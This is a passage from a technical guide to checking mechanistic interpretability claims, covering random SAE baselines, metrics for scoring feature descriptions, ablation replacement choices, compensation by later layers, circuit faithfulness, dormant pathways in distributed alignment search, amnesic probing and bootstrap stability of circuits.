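- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points;
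- a frozen encoder, whose random weights decide which inputs excite each feature, while the activation thresholds and the decoder are free to learn.

In this check, the language model keeps its trained weights and the SAE is partly random, whereas in the earlier check Heap and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on random language models.

The main comparison used SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B. They scored the SAEs in three ways besides reconstruction. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 200 features, and a second copy used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature. For probing, they picked the feature that best separated, for example, positive from negative reviews, and trained a classifier on it alone. For editing, they replaced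 feature values for "Paris" with values for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

The paper's headline is that the baselines match the trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Each of these figures comes from whichever baseline did best on that measure. The fuller results for BatchTopK look less even:

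| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Score without any useful information | 0 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |

Choosing the best baseline for each measure is a fair way to test whether a good score on that measure is enough to validate an SAE, since one counterexample shows that it isn't. It doesn't show that a random SAE is as good as a trained one overall, because no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure.

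The last row of the table, which matters most for editing, averages how often the edit changes the target fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama 3 8B confirms this: it scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and probes on its features did no better than chance. So on Gemma, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better than doing nothing, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is a real advantage.

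The soft-frozen decoder does match the trained SAE on editing, but its directions are not as random as they sound. A direction d that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start r can still take the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training can therefore give it a similarity of 0.6 with a feature of its choice. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has essentially no chance of lining up exactly with a given feature, which is true, but a partial match of 0.6 may be good enough for editing. With the limit tightened to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

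Probing is the weakest of these tests at distinguishing a trained SAE from a random one. Even with completely random directions, the best single feature predicted a concept nearly as well as the best one from a trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to dictionary size, since some of the 73,728 features will track any given concept by chance. The gap was wider at a later layer of Gemma, where the trained SAE scored 0.81 and the random one 0.76.

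Each SAE was trained three times. The fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. With so few runs, the remaining comparisons can't establish that the two versions are equal. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves, and these results support that more modest reading.

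One possible defence of SAEs is that their features carry meaning in groups, so testing them one at a time is unfair. When Korznikov and colleagues trained the probing classifier on five features instead of one, the trained SAEs beat the best baseline by about 3 to 8%. This modestly supports the defence, but it doesn't help a user who wants to label or edit individual features.

Anyone training an SAE can run this check by training the three baselines on the same data with the same settings. On Gemma 2 2B, training took about 12 hours per SAE on one A100 GPU. The user should report every baseline's score on every measure, along with the score an uninformative SAE would get. The check is as important for TopK as for the others, because TopK's success on artificial data did not carry over to Gemma, where its partly random versions were also competitive.

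### Features that appear only in a larger SAE

The user chooses the number of features, and this choice affects which features appear. Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace a similar feature that the smaller SAE already had. Others improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction when added, so they carried information it had missed.

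However, a larger dictionary does more than add missing features. Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and found that many of those directions were combinations of features from a smaller SAE. We would expect this if larger SAEs learn merged features like "red square".

If an SAE has no feature for deception, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. Finding such a feature also doesn't show that it is a basic unit of the model. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the SAE size that suits the task, which is reasonable for a practical tool. Before claiming that a feature is one of the model's own units, the user should check that it appears in SAEs of two or three sizes, and in SAEs of the same size trained from different random starts.

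### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

A feature description is a prediction about which inputs will activate the feature. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a small example to show how easily a wrong prediction can score well. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active for the first three, so the right description is "pet".

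Recall is the share of neuron-activating pictures that fit the description. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that do both divided by the number that do at least one.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| cat | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
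| pet | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because it covers all three activating pictures, but so would "picture". "Cat" has perfect precision even though it misses two of them. Only IoU ranks "pet" above the other descriptions.

A feature's description can be too narrow because it covers only one of several things that activate the feature, or too broad because it leaves out a condition, such as "bird" for a feature that needs a bird in flight. Both mistakes are common. A user can measure recall by checking that the description fits the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly, and precision by writing new passages that fit the description and checking that they activate the feature.

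### Testing the score itself

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests for any scoring metric. They start with a neuron, its correct concept, and a list labeling which inputs contain that concept. In the missing-labels test, they delete each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add positive labels at random until there are twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound metric should give the altered list a lower score than the original in both tests.

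They counted a drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a metric had to drop for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly. Of 18 metrics, five passed:

- Pearson correlation
- cosine similarity
- AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall
- F1
- IoU

Recall never dropped in the extra-labels test, and precision dropped for only 46% of real neurons in the missing-labels test. Plain accuracy failed both tests. In the extra-labels test, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive inputs) dropped for 54% of real neurons and AUROC for 59%.

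These last two failures affect much of the evidence on SAEs. Heap and colleagues scored descriptions by AUROC. Korznikov and colleagues used accuracy on 50 activating and 50 random inactive passages, which amounts to balanced accuracy. Tigges and colleagues report that their descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will fire, but they also used random text for comparison.

Some tests can miss a description's mistakes because most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and its description fits those 100 and 900 others. Only 10% of the passages that fit the description activate the feature, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 0.10. But the 900 mistakes are less than 1% of the inactive passages, so balanced accuracy is 99.5%. A test with 50 random inactive passages would include 0.45 of these mistakes on average, and usually none.

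A user can correct for this without judging all 100,000 passages. Let p be the share of passages in which the feature is active, r the share of active passages that fit the description, and f the share of inactive passages that fit it. Then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

In the example, p = 0.001, r = 1 and f ≈ 0.009, which gives 0.10. The user can estimate r from a few dozen active passages that include both weak and strong activations, but needs a random sample of thousands of inactive passages to estimate such a small f. Near misses, such as passages about bears for a "pet" feature, also help show how a description fails, but the user should score them separately because they would inflate f.

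Another common shortcut is to take half the test passages from the strongest activations and half at random. Correlation passes both tests when the inputs are a random sample, but it fails the extra-labels test with this mixture. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on neurons whose function they knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. They used AUPRC to measure how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. Ordinary correlation scored highest, at 0.88, while correlation with the mixed sample scored 0.66, about the same as recall.

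The two tests set only a minimum standard. Cosine similarity passes both, but it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. The results were essentially the same when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories, which addresses the objection that real descriptions don't go wrong at random.

### From a good description to a tested consequence

A description can predict activity well and still miss what the feature does. For example, an automated description of the "John" neuron predicts when the neuron is active but doesn't mention John. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often the effect of removing an SAE feature supports a convincing label for it.

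The paper separates the test that leads researchers to accept a candidate from a second test of something that should follow if the interpretation is right. It then defines three rates:

- The null acceptance rate is the share of deliberately empty candidates that pass the first test.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known genuine candidates that pass the first test.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the nulls, that also pass the second test.

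An example from physics shows why the first rate matters. The current value of a simplified description of a physical system should be enough to predict the description's later values. A description that replaces every state with zero meets this requirement perfectly, because its value is always zero. It passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems while containing no information about any of them.

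The first test for SAEs was enrichment. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. For each feature, they divided each token's frequency as the next token when the feature was active by its usual frequency, and accepted the feature if the highest ratio was above 4. They tried four nulls on each of the four layers: a random direction, a real feature with its coordinates scrambled, a noisy copy of a real feature, and a feature that was almost never active. None of the 16 nulls passed.

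The second test was ablation. The researchers took the 150 most enriched features from each layer, subtracted each one's contribution from the residual stream, and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. If C is the feature's token, the specificity score is

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / SE

where ΔL_C is the rise in loss where C comes next, ΔL_other is the rise everywhere else, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A feature passed if S was above 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive, meaning that its removal hurt the prediction of C more than it hurt other predictions.

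Of the 405 features the researchers could evaluate, 45% passed. For comparison, they ablated other features from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but had a different token. Only 0.5% of these matched controls passed. Enrichment is therefore good evidence that a feature is related to its token, but more than half of even the most enriched features lacked the specific effect their label suggests.

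The perfect score on the nulls was easy to get. Every null had an enrichment of 1.2 or less, while the real features that the noisy copies came from had values between 137 and 187. Almost any threshold would have separated the two groups, and the paper concedes that this set of nulls "tests little". A better null would have an enrichment much closer to the threshold.

The 45% leaves out 191 of the 600 selected features because their tokens were too rare in the test text. For 118 of those, the token was the "send" in "Townsend", which had appeared 140 times in one article and never in the test text. Counting all the untestable features as failures would lower the rate to 31%. The researchers wrote down their main comparison before the first run, which gave 46% against 7% for the controls, but they changed several parts of the procedure after seeing that result.

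A feature may also fail because the ablation test is too weak to detect its effect. To check the test's sensitivity, the researchers ablated directions chosen to have a strong influence on each token. The test detected 90% of these directions in Pythia-160M, where 40% of the enriched features passed and none of the controls did. It would probably detect a smaller share of ordinary features, whose effects should be weaker. In Pythia-410M, ablating the chosen directions often hurt other predictions more than the intended one, so failures there are harder to interpret.

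The result also depends on the intervention. When the researchers activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% made their token more likely, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. This second experiment had no matched controls, so some of those increases may be side effects of disturbing the model. Still, "adding this feature promotes the token" and "the model relies on this feature to predict the token" are different claims, and a description such as "the Townsend feature" doesn't distinguish between them.

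## Ablation: does the named part do the work?

A feature, an attention head or a circuit can pass every check so far and still contribute nothing to the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Removing it is the obvious test, and the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the part, and write down which behaviour should suffer without it and which should not.
2. Choose a replacement value, since later layers need some number to work with.
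3. Choose prompts that played no role in finding the part.
4. Choose the metric.
5. Repeat the ablation on random parts of the same kind, in the same layers, with activations of similar size.

The part passes if removing it damages the named behaviour more than removing nearly any of the random parts does, and leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. The p-value is calculated the same way as in the comparison with random models. For example, if a claim names three heads, and removing each of 99 random sets of three heads does less damage, then p = 1/100.

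The choice of metric matters in ablation. Much of the evidence on ablation comes from indirect object identification (IOI), the task described earlier in which GPT-2 should answer "Mary" and not "John". The usual metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the score that the model converts into a probability. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports an average difference of about 3.5 for the smallest GPT-2. A difference of 3.5 makes the right name e^3.5 ≈ 33 times as probable as the wrong one.

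If those were the only two possible words, "Mary" would have a probability of 97%. Removing a head that supplies half the logit difference lowers this to 85%. Removing a head that works against "Mary" raises the difference to 5, but the probability only to 99.3%. A user who looks at probabilities could easily miss the second head. Zhang and Nanda compared patching metrics in 2024 and recommended the logit difference partly for this reason. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, also warn that switching between logits and probabilities can change which components rank as important.

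### What to put in the part's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the common replacements and add one of their own:

- **Zero ablation** sets the part's output to zero.
- **Mean ablation** uses the part's average output over many prompts.
- **Resample ablation** uses its output on another prompt, chosen at random.
- **Counterfactual ablation** uses its output on a matched prompt that lacks the relevant information, such as the same sentence with different names.
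- **Optimal ablation** uses whichever constant does the least damage. Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

In symbols, if M(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x and M(x, a) is its output with the part fixed at a, the optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between M(x, a) and M(x)

The choice can reverse a conclusion. Suppose two parts each add a number to a model's output, and the metric is the average size of the change when one is ablated. Part A adds 4 on three quarters of the prompts and 8 on the rest. Part B adds −2 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half.

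| Replacement | Damage from ablating A | Damage from ablating B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 2 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 2 |
| Resample | 1.5 | 2 |
| Optimal | 1 | 2 |

Zero ablation makes A look two and a half times as important as B, but the other methods rank B first. Most of what A adds is the same for every prompt. The model may well need that constant, but can't use it to distinguish prompts, so whether it counts towards A's importance depends on the claim being tested.

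Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. Deletion removes the information that the part carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, as when a resampled activation carries the name of someone who isn't in the sentence. Every constant replacement deletes the same information, so any damage beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing. A random replacement can't do less damage on average than the best constant, because its expected damage is an average over constants.

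On IOI, the spoofing was large. For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. Its ranking of components also agreed best with that of counterfactual ablation. The rank correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

Optimal ablation needs a separate optimisation for each part, and the user should measure the damage on prompts that were not used in the optimisation. Because the value is chosen only to preserve the behaviour, it might do so in a way the model never normally would.

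Zero ablation can also reverse or strengthen a signal instead of removing it, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows by placing all replacements on one scale. If a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one, the midpoint, 2, favours neither answer. Setting the neuron to 0 on the true statement gives a signal for "false" twice as strong as the one from the real false statement, because 0 is twice as far from the midpoint as 1 is. Setting it to 0 on the false statement doubles the signal that was already there. Mean ablation lands near the midpoint on average, though not for every pair of statements.

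Counterfactual ablation is therefore a good default when matched prompts exist. Matched prompts may be impossible to construct for behaviours such as "writes helpful answers", and mean ablation is then a reasonable fallback. In either case, a user should try at least two replacements, because a result that appears under only one may be caused by the replacement rather than the ablated part.

### When later layers make up the loss

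Removing an important part can have little effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model while it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can change.

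For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation should disrupt later layers too. When a middle layer was ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. So if a layer adds 2.0 to the answer's logit, removing it might lower the logit by only 0.6, and a researcher who saw only that drop would underestimate the layer's contribution by a factor of more than three.

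After the ablation, a later attention layer often helped compensate by adding more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. An earlier explanation was that models learn such backups from dropout during training, but DeepMind trained this model without dropout.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that anything is being repaired. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They then turned that signal down by degrees and measured what other directions, later in the network, contributed. If λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for the normal run and −1 for a full swap to the opposite answer, a later direction's contribution was roughly

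E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" and γ are constants for that direction. In 52 of the 81 directions they tested, γ was reliably negative, so the direction worked against the signal. These "counterweights" oppose the signal in the normal run as well. Ablation takes the signal away, the opposition shrinks in proportion, and the result looks like a repair.

A true backup would switch on only when the signal fell below some level, which would bend the line. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two other values fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. But both of those values lay between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might have predicted the results equally well. The four models also did only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues had selected directions whose output related to words such as "true" and "false".

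*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that relaxed suppression explains only part of the recovery. With ten retrieval heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, other components restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from heads and MLPs outside those known to suppress the model's leading answer. That figure doesn't settle the dispute, because it shows which components changed but not whether they had been responding in proportion all along.

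A small total effect from ablating a part is poor evidence that the part does nothing. A user should also report the direct effect, and ablate parts together as well as singly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how much ablating parts together can help. GPT-2 small has eight documented backup heads for the IOI task. Ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one alone separated the backups from other heads with an AUROC of only 0.60. Ranking them by how much that damage grew once the three main heads were also ablated raised the AUROC to 0.94.

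### Removing a circuit, and keeping only the circuit

Ablating a part tests whether the behaviour needs it. Keeping the part and ablating everything else tests whether it is enough. The two tests can give different results. When two heads can each produce a refusal alone, as in the earlier example, neither is necessary because either is enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, a term from philosophy, and treats it as the main reason that causal methods give ambiguous results. Conversely, a head that reads the names from the sentence may be necessary but still produce nothing without the heads that use those names.

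For circuits, researchers usually report faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when only the circuit is left intact. This score isn't a property of the circuit alone, since even the order of averaging and dividing can change it. For example, if the full model has logit differences of 1 and 6 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has 2 and 3, dividing the averages gives 2.5/3.5, or 71%. Averaging the two ratios, 200% and 50%, gives 125%.

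In 2024, Miller and colleagues examined such choices for published circuits. Faithfulness scores changed with the replacement value, with whether the researcher ablated whole heads or only the connections between them, and with whether the circuit was specific to certain token positions. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit. The replacement also changes what the circuit has to do. If the rest of the model runs on the same sentence with different names, the circuit only has to supply the names, but if the rest is set to zero, the circuit also has to work without any information the model had computed about grammar and topic. Two scores are therefore comparable only if all these settings match.

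A high score is also easy to get by including too much, since the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself. Lan and colleagues give the condition that rules this out. If D(C) is the gap between circuit C and the full model, then for every part k of the circuit

D(C without k) > D(C)

In practice, almost any removal changes the gap a little, so the condition needs a threshold. Shi and colleagues supplied one in 2024, in a set of hypothesis tests for circuits. Their minimality test checks whether removing a part matters more than removing a part from a random path that the researcher has added to the circuit. Their equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a given prompt. In their independence test, the researcher ablates the circuit and checks whether what remains still carries information about the model's original output.

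Because these standards are strict, Shi and colleagues added two looser tests that use random circuits for comparison. The first checks whether the proposed circuit preserves the behaviour better than random circuits do, and the second checks whether removing it does more damage than removing random parts from outside it. Of the six circuits they tested, those that programmers had written into synthetic models met the strict criteria, while those that researchers had discovered in trained transformers, including the IOI circuit, met the criteria to varying degrees. The discovered circuits may still be useful summaries, but calling one "the circuit for IOI" is a stronger claim. Even when a circuit passes every test, other circuits may fit equally well.

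Standard benchmarks make circuit-finding methods easier to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) scores each method across a range of circuit sizes, so a method can't score well just by working at one size. The best methods either estimated each connection's effect from gradients or learned which connections to keep. A second part of MIB tests methods for locating a variable, such as the position of a name, inside the activations. A supervised search for directions did best on this part, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. But this part scores interventions by whether they produce the expected answer, which they can do for the wrong reason.

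### Activations the model never produces

Suppose a model's natural activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of patching eventually produces activations outside the natural region unless the region is a box aligned with the axes. The paper also reports unnatural activations in practice after patching with average differences, SAE reconstruction, and a search for causal directions.

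Often this does no harm, because later layers ignore the unnatural component. Grant and colleagues use a tiny network to show how it can go wrong. The network gives an input a score, and any score above zero means class A. It has two class A activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 and 0.5, and two class B activations, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which score 0. One of its three hidden units computes

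max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

which is zero for all four.

To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and scores 0.5, just like a real member of class A. But the entire score comes from the unit that is inactive on every natural input, so the patch produces the right answer through a route the network never uses. The patch also changes the class of the second B activation, this time through an ordinary unit, so whether it works through a route the network uses can depend on the prompt.

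Moving the patched activation back among the natural ones turns the unit off in this example, but it is only a partial repair, because a point between natural activations may not be one itself. The nearest point between the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0 even though both of those activations belong to class A.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such cases in language models. They planted hidden units in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each unit's threshold was just above the highest value any benchmark prompt produced, so the prompts never activated it, but an intervention could. Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions had depended on the planted units by switching the units off and checking whether the answer flipped back.

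Measuring how far the patched activation is from normal ones did not reliably detect the wrong-mechanism successes on a task about "he" and "she". Two common distance measures identified them with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing, because they tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation can alter the decision through a planted unit, while the real mechanism often needs a larger change.

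Checking the neurons downstream of the patch worked better. Their method reruns the patched model while holding every later MLP neuron within the range it shows in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. On the three larger models, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was abnormal.

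In models without planted units, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range, so this kind of failure appears rare in those models. As a positive control, Liu and Chen ran the same measurement on models with planted pathways, where it flagged 80 to 94% of the cases that pushed neurons out of range and at most 2.6% of the others. The clamping check is still worth running, particularly after an intervention that multiplies an activation or searches for a direction.

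### Waking a dormant pathway

Searches for directions need particular care. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the usual method for the causal mapping described earlier, finds directions by gradient descent. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a search can succeed even when the model doesn't contain the variable being sought.

Two dimensions are enough to see how. Let an activation be (d, e). The first number differs between prompts, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second number affects the output, but it is zero on every prompt. Prompt A has the activation (1, 0) and prompt B has (−1, 0). Patching from A into B along a direction v of length 1 gives

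patched = B + (A·v − B·v) v

Swapping d alone changes nothing, because the model doesn't read it. Swapping e alone changes nothing, because it is zero in both. But take the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. Then A·v − B·v = √2, and

patched = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The difference in d has carried over into e, which was zero on every prompt and is now 1. The output changes as though the patch had copied a real variable from A.

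MLP layers offer plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 internal activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on one of these layers during the IOI task, looking for the position of the repeated name. As a test, they removed the part of the direction that the model doesn't read and patched along what was left. For comparison, they did the same with a direction in the residual stream. A shift of 100% brings the two names level on average:

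| What they patched | Shift in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect, as expected from the two-dimensional example, while the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of it. If the layer carried the name's position, copying the whole layer (first row) should have transferred it.

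In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the inventors of DAS object that the test can reject a genuine direction, using Makelov and colleagues' own toy network as their example. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the third value carries the signal. Yet when Wu and colleagues split that direction into its connected and disconnected parts and patched from x = 5 into x = 1, the connected part alone moved the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the way to 5.

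This figure depends on leaving the connected part at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching along the whole line that the connected part spans, which moves the output all the way to 5, so the genuine direction passes. But the toy network has only one output, and therefore only one connected direction, (0, 2, 1), so the illusory direction has the same connected part and passes too. The test can't separate the two in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' wider point but not their figure. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden values swaps the genuine and illusory directions.

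Wu and colleagues also argue that flipping 4% of answers means DAS found nothing, and that a percentage shift in logits can exaggerate an effect. For example, a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a shift of about 50%. Percentages can exaggerate in this way, but GPT-2 starts from odds of about 33 to 1 on this task, and a 46.7% shift would cut them to roughly 6 to 1, a change that needs an explanation.

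Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and also concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the name's position. They object mainly to the word "illusion", since a dormant pathway is a real fact about the network. This distinction matters little to a user who claims that the model *normally* uses a direction. That claim is doubtful if intervening on the direction works but intervening on the whole component doesn't, or if the effect vanishes when the disconnected part is removed. The user should also train DAS on many examples and test it on others. In a second experiment, on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair, and Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may only return that pair's answer.

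It remains uncertain how often real models contain usable dormant pathways. When Liu and Chen planted dormant pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on the "he" and "she" task went through them. In unmodified models, they barred DAS from the directions most likely to hold the real signal. When they barred only the strongest general direction and the one DAS had found before, DAS still succeeded on about a quarter to a third of examples in Pythia-6.9B. None of those successes showed signs of a dormant pathway, but about 30% of the successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B did show them. A high DAS success rate is therefore weak evidence about the normal mechanism until the user has run these checks.

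### Removing input words and probed properties

Input attributions allow a simpler ablation. If a map marks "not" and "good" as the most important words in a review, the user can delete them and see whether the label changes. But the edited review may again be unlike the model's training data. A review missing the 30% of its words ranked most important is barely English, and the model may fail for that reason alone.

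Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain in 2019 to deal with this. For an image classifier, the researcher uses the attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, then replaces the top-ranked share with a neutral colour. The researcher then trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with blanked-out pixels, a fall in accuracy must come from lost information. A random ranking provides the baseline. Several popular attribution methods were no better than random at finding the pixels that mattered.

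Retraining changes what the test measures, however, because the new model can learn from whatever clues remain. If nearly every negative review contains both "dreadful" and "refund", deleting "dreadful" barely affects a retrained model's accuracy, even if the original model relied on that word entirely. The test therefore measures how well a ranking finds information in the data, and only indirectly whether it explains a given model. It also takes a lot of computation. Comparing three methods and a random ranking, at five levels of deletion with five runs each, requires 100 trained models, which nobody will do for a large language model. Fine-tuning a small classifier repeatedly is feasible, but the result applies only to that classifier. For a large model, a better substitute is to replace words with plausible alternatives and compare the effect with that of replacing random words, although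 the edited text will still be somewhat unnatural.

For probes, the equivalent test is amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. It addresses the gap that the tense experiments exposed, where a probe could read a property that was useless to the network. The researcher trains a linear probe with weights w and removes its direction from every activation:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

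The property may still be readable from another direction, so the researcher trains a new probe on x′, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe predicts the property better than guessing. The researcher then runs the rest of the model on the altered activations. If the model's predictions get worse, it may have been using the property.

Removing many directions from an activation does damage regardless of what they encode, so a drop in performance after removing a property doesn't prove that the model used it. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In BERT, they found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the model's word predictions worsened when that property was removed.

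Amnesic probing assumes that the procedure removes the whole concept, an assumption Lin and Liu, in *Position*, list for all ablations of this kind. A linear procedure can leave traces that a later MLP can use, and attention can bring the property back from other token positions. The procedure can also remove too much. If past-tense sentences in the data usually mention dates, erasing tense will erase some information about dates. A user can check for both problems by training a small nonlinear probe for tense and a linear probe for dates on the altered activations, at the ablated layer and again a few layers later.

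## Repeating the analysis and looking for rival explanations

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit of 20 connections, and it passes the ablation tests. The same search on fresh prompts might return a different set of 20. Even if it returns the same circuit every time, a rival explanation that the search didn't cover might pass the same tests. Using more prompts usually makes the search results more stable, but it can't rule out a rival that fits all of those prompts.

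### What to vary, and how to measure the spread

An explanation can change with any of these:

- the sample of prompts, and their wording
- the random seed, for anything the user trains, such as a probe or an SAE
- the settings, such as the replacement value, the formula that scores each component, and the cut-off for including it

Changing one at a time shows where the instability comes from. Changing several together shows how large it is overall.

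The bootstrap measures how much the results depend on the sample, without requiring new prompts. The user draws N prompts at random from a dataset of N, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. Each prompt keeps its matched counterfactual. The user reruns the whole analysis on the new dataset, then repeats the draw and the analysis 100 times.

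The usual measure of how far two circuits agree is the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

Two circuits of 20 connections that share 16 have J = 16/24, or 0.67. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if the average J over all pairs of resamples is above 0.8. Two circuits of 20 must share at least 18 connections to exceed that threshold. The user should also report how often each connection appeared, because the average can be low even when some connections appear in every resample.

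### How stable circuits are

Circuit searches usually score each connection by how much the output changes when that connection is patched, average the scores over prompts, and keep the highest-scoring connections. Exact scoring takes a separate run for every connection and prompt, so most researchers estimate the effects from gradients. A popular method, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps between a prompt and its counterfactual.

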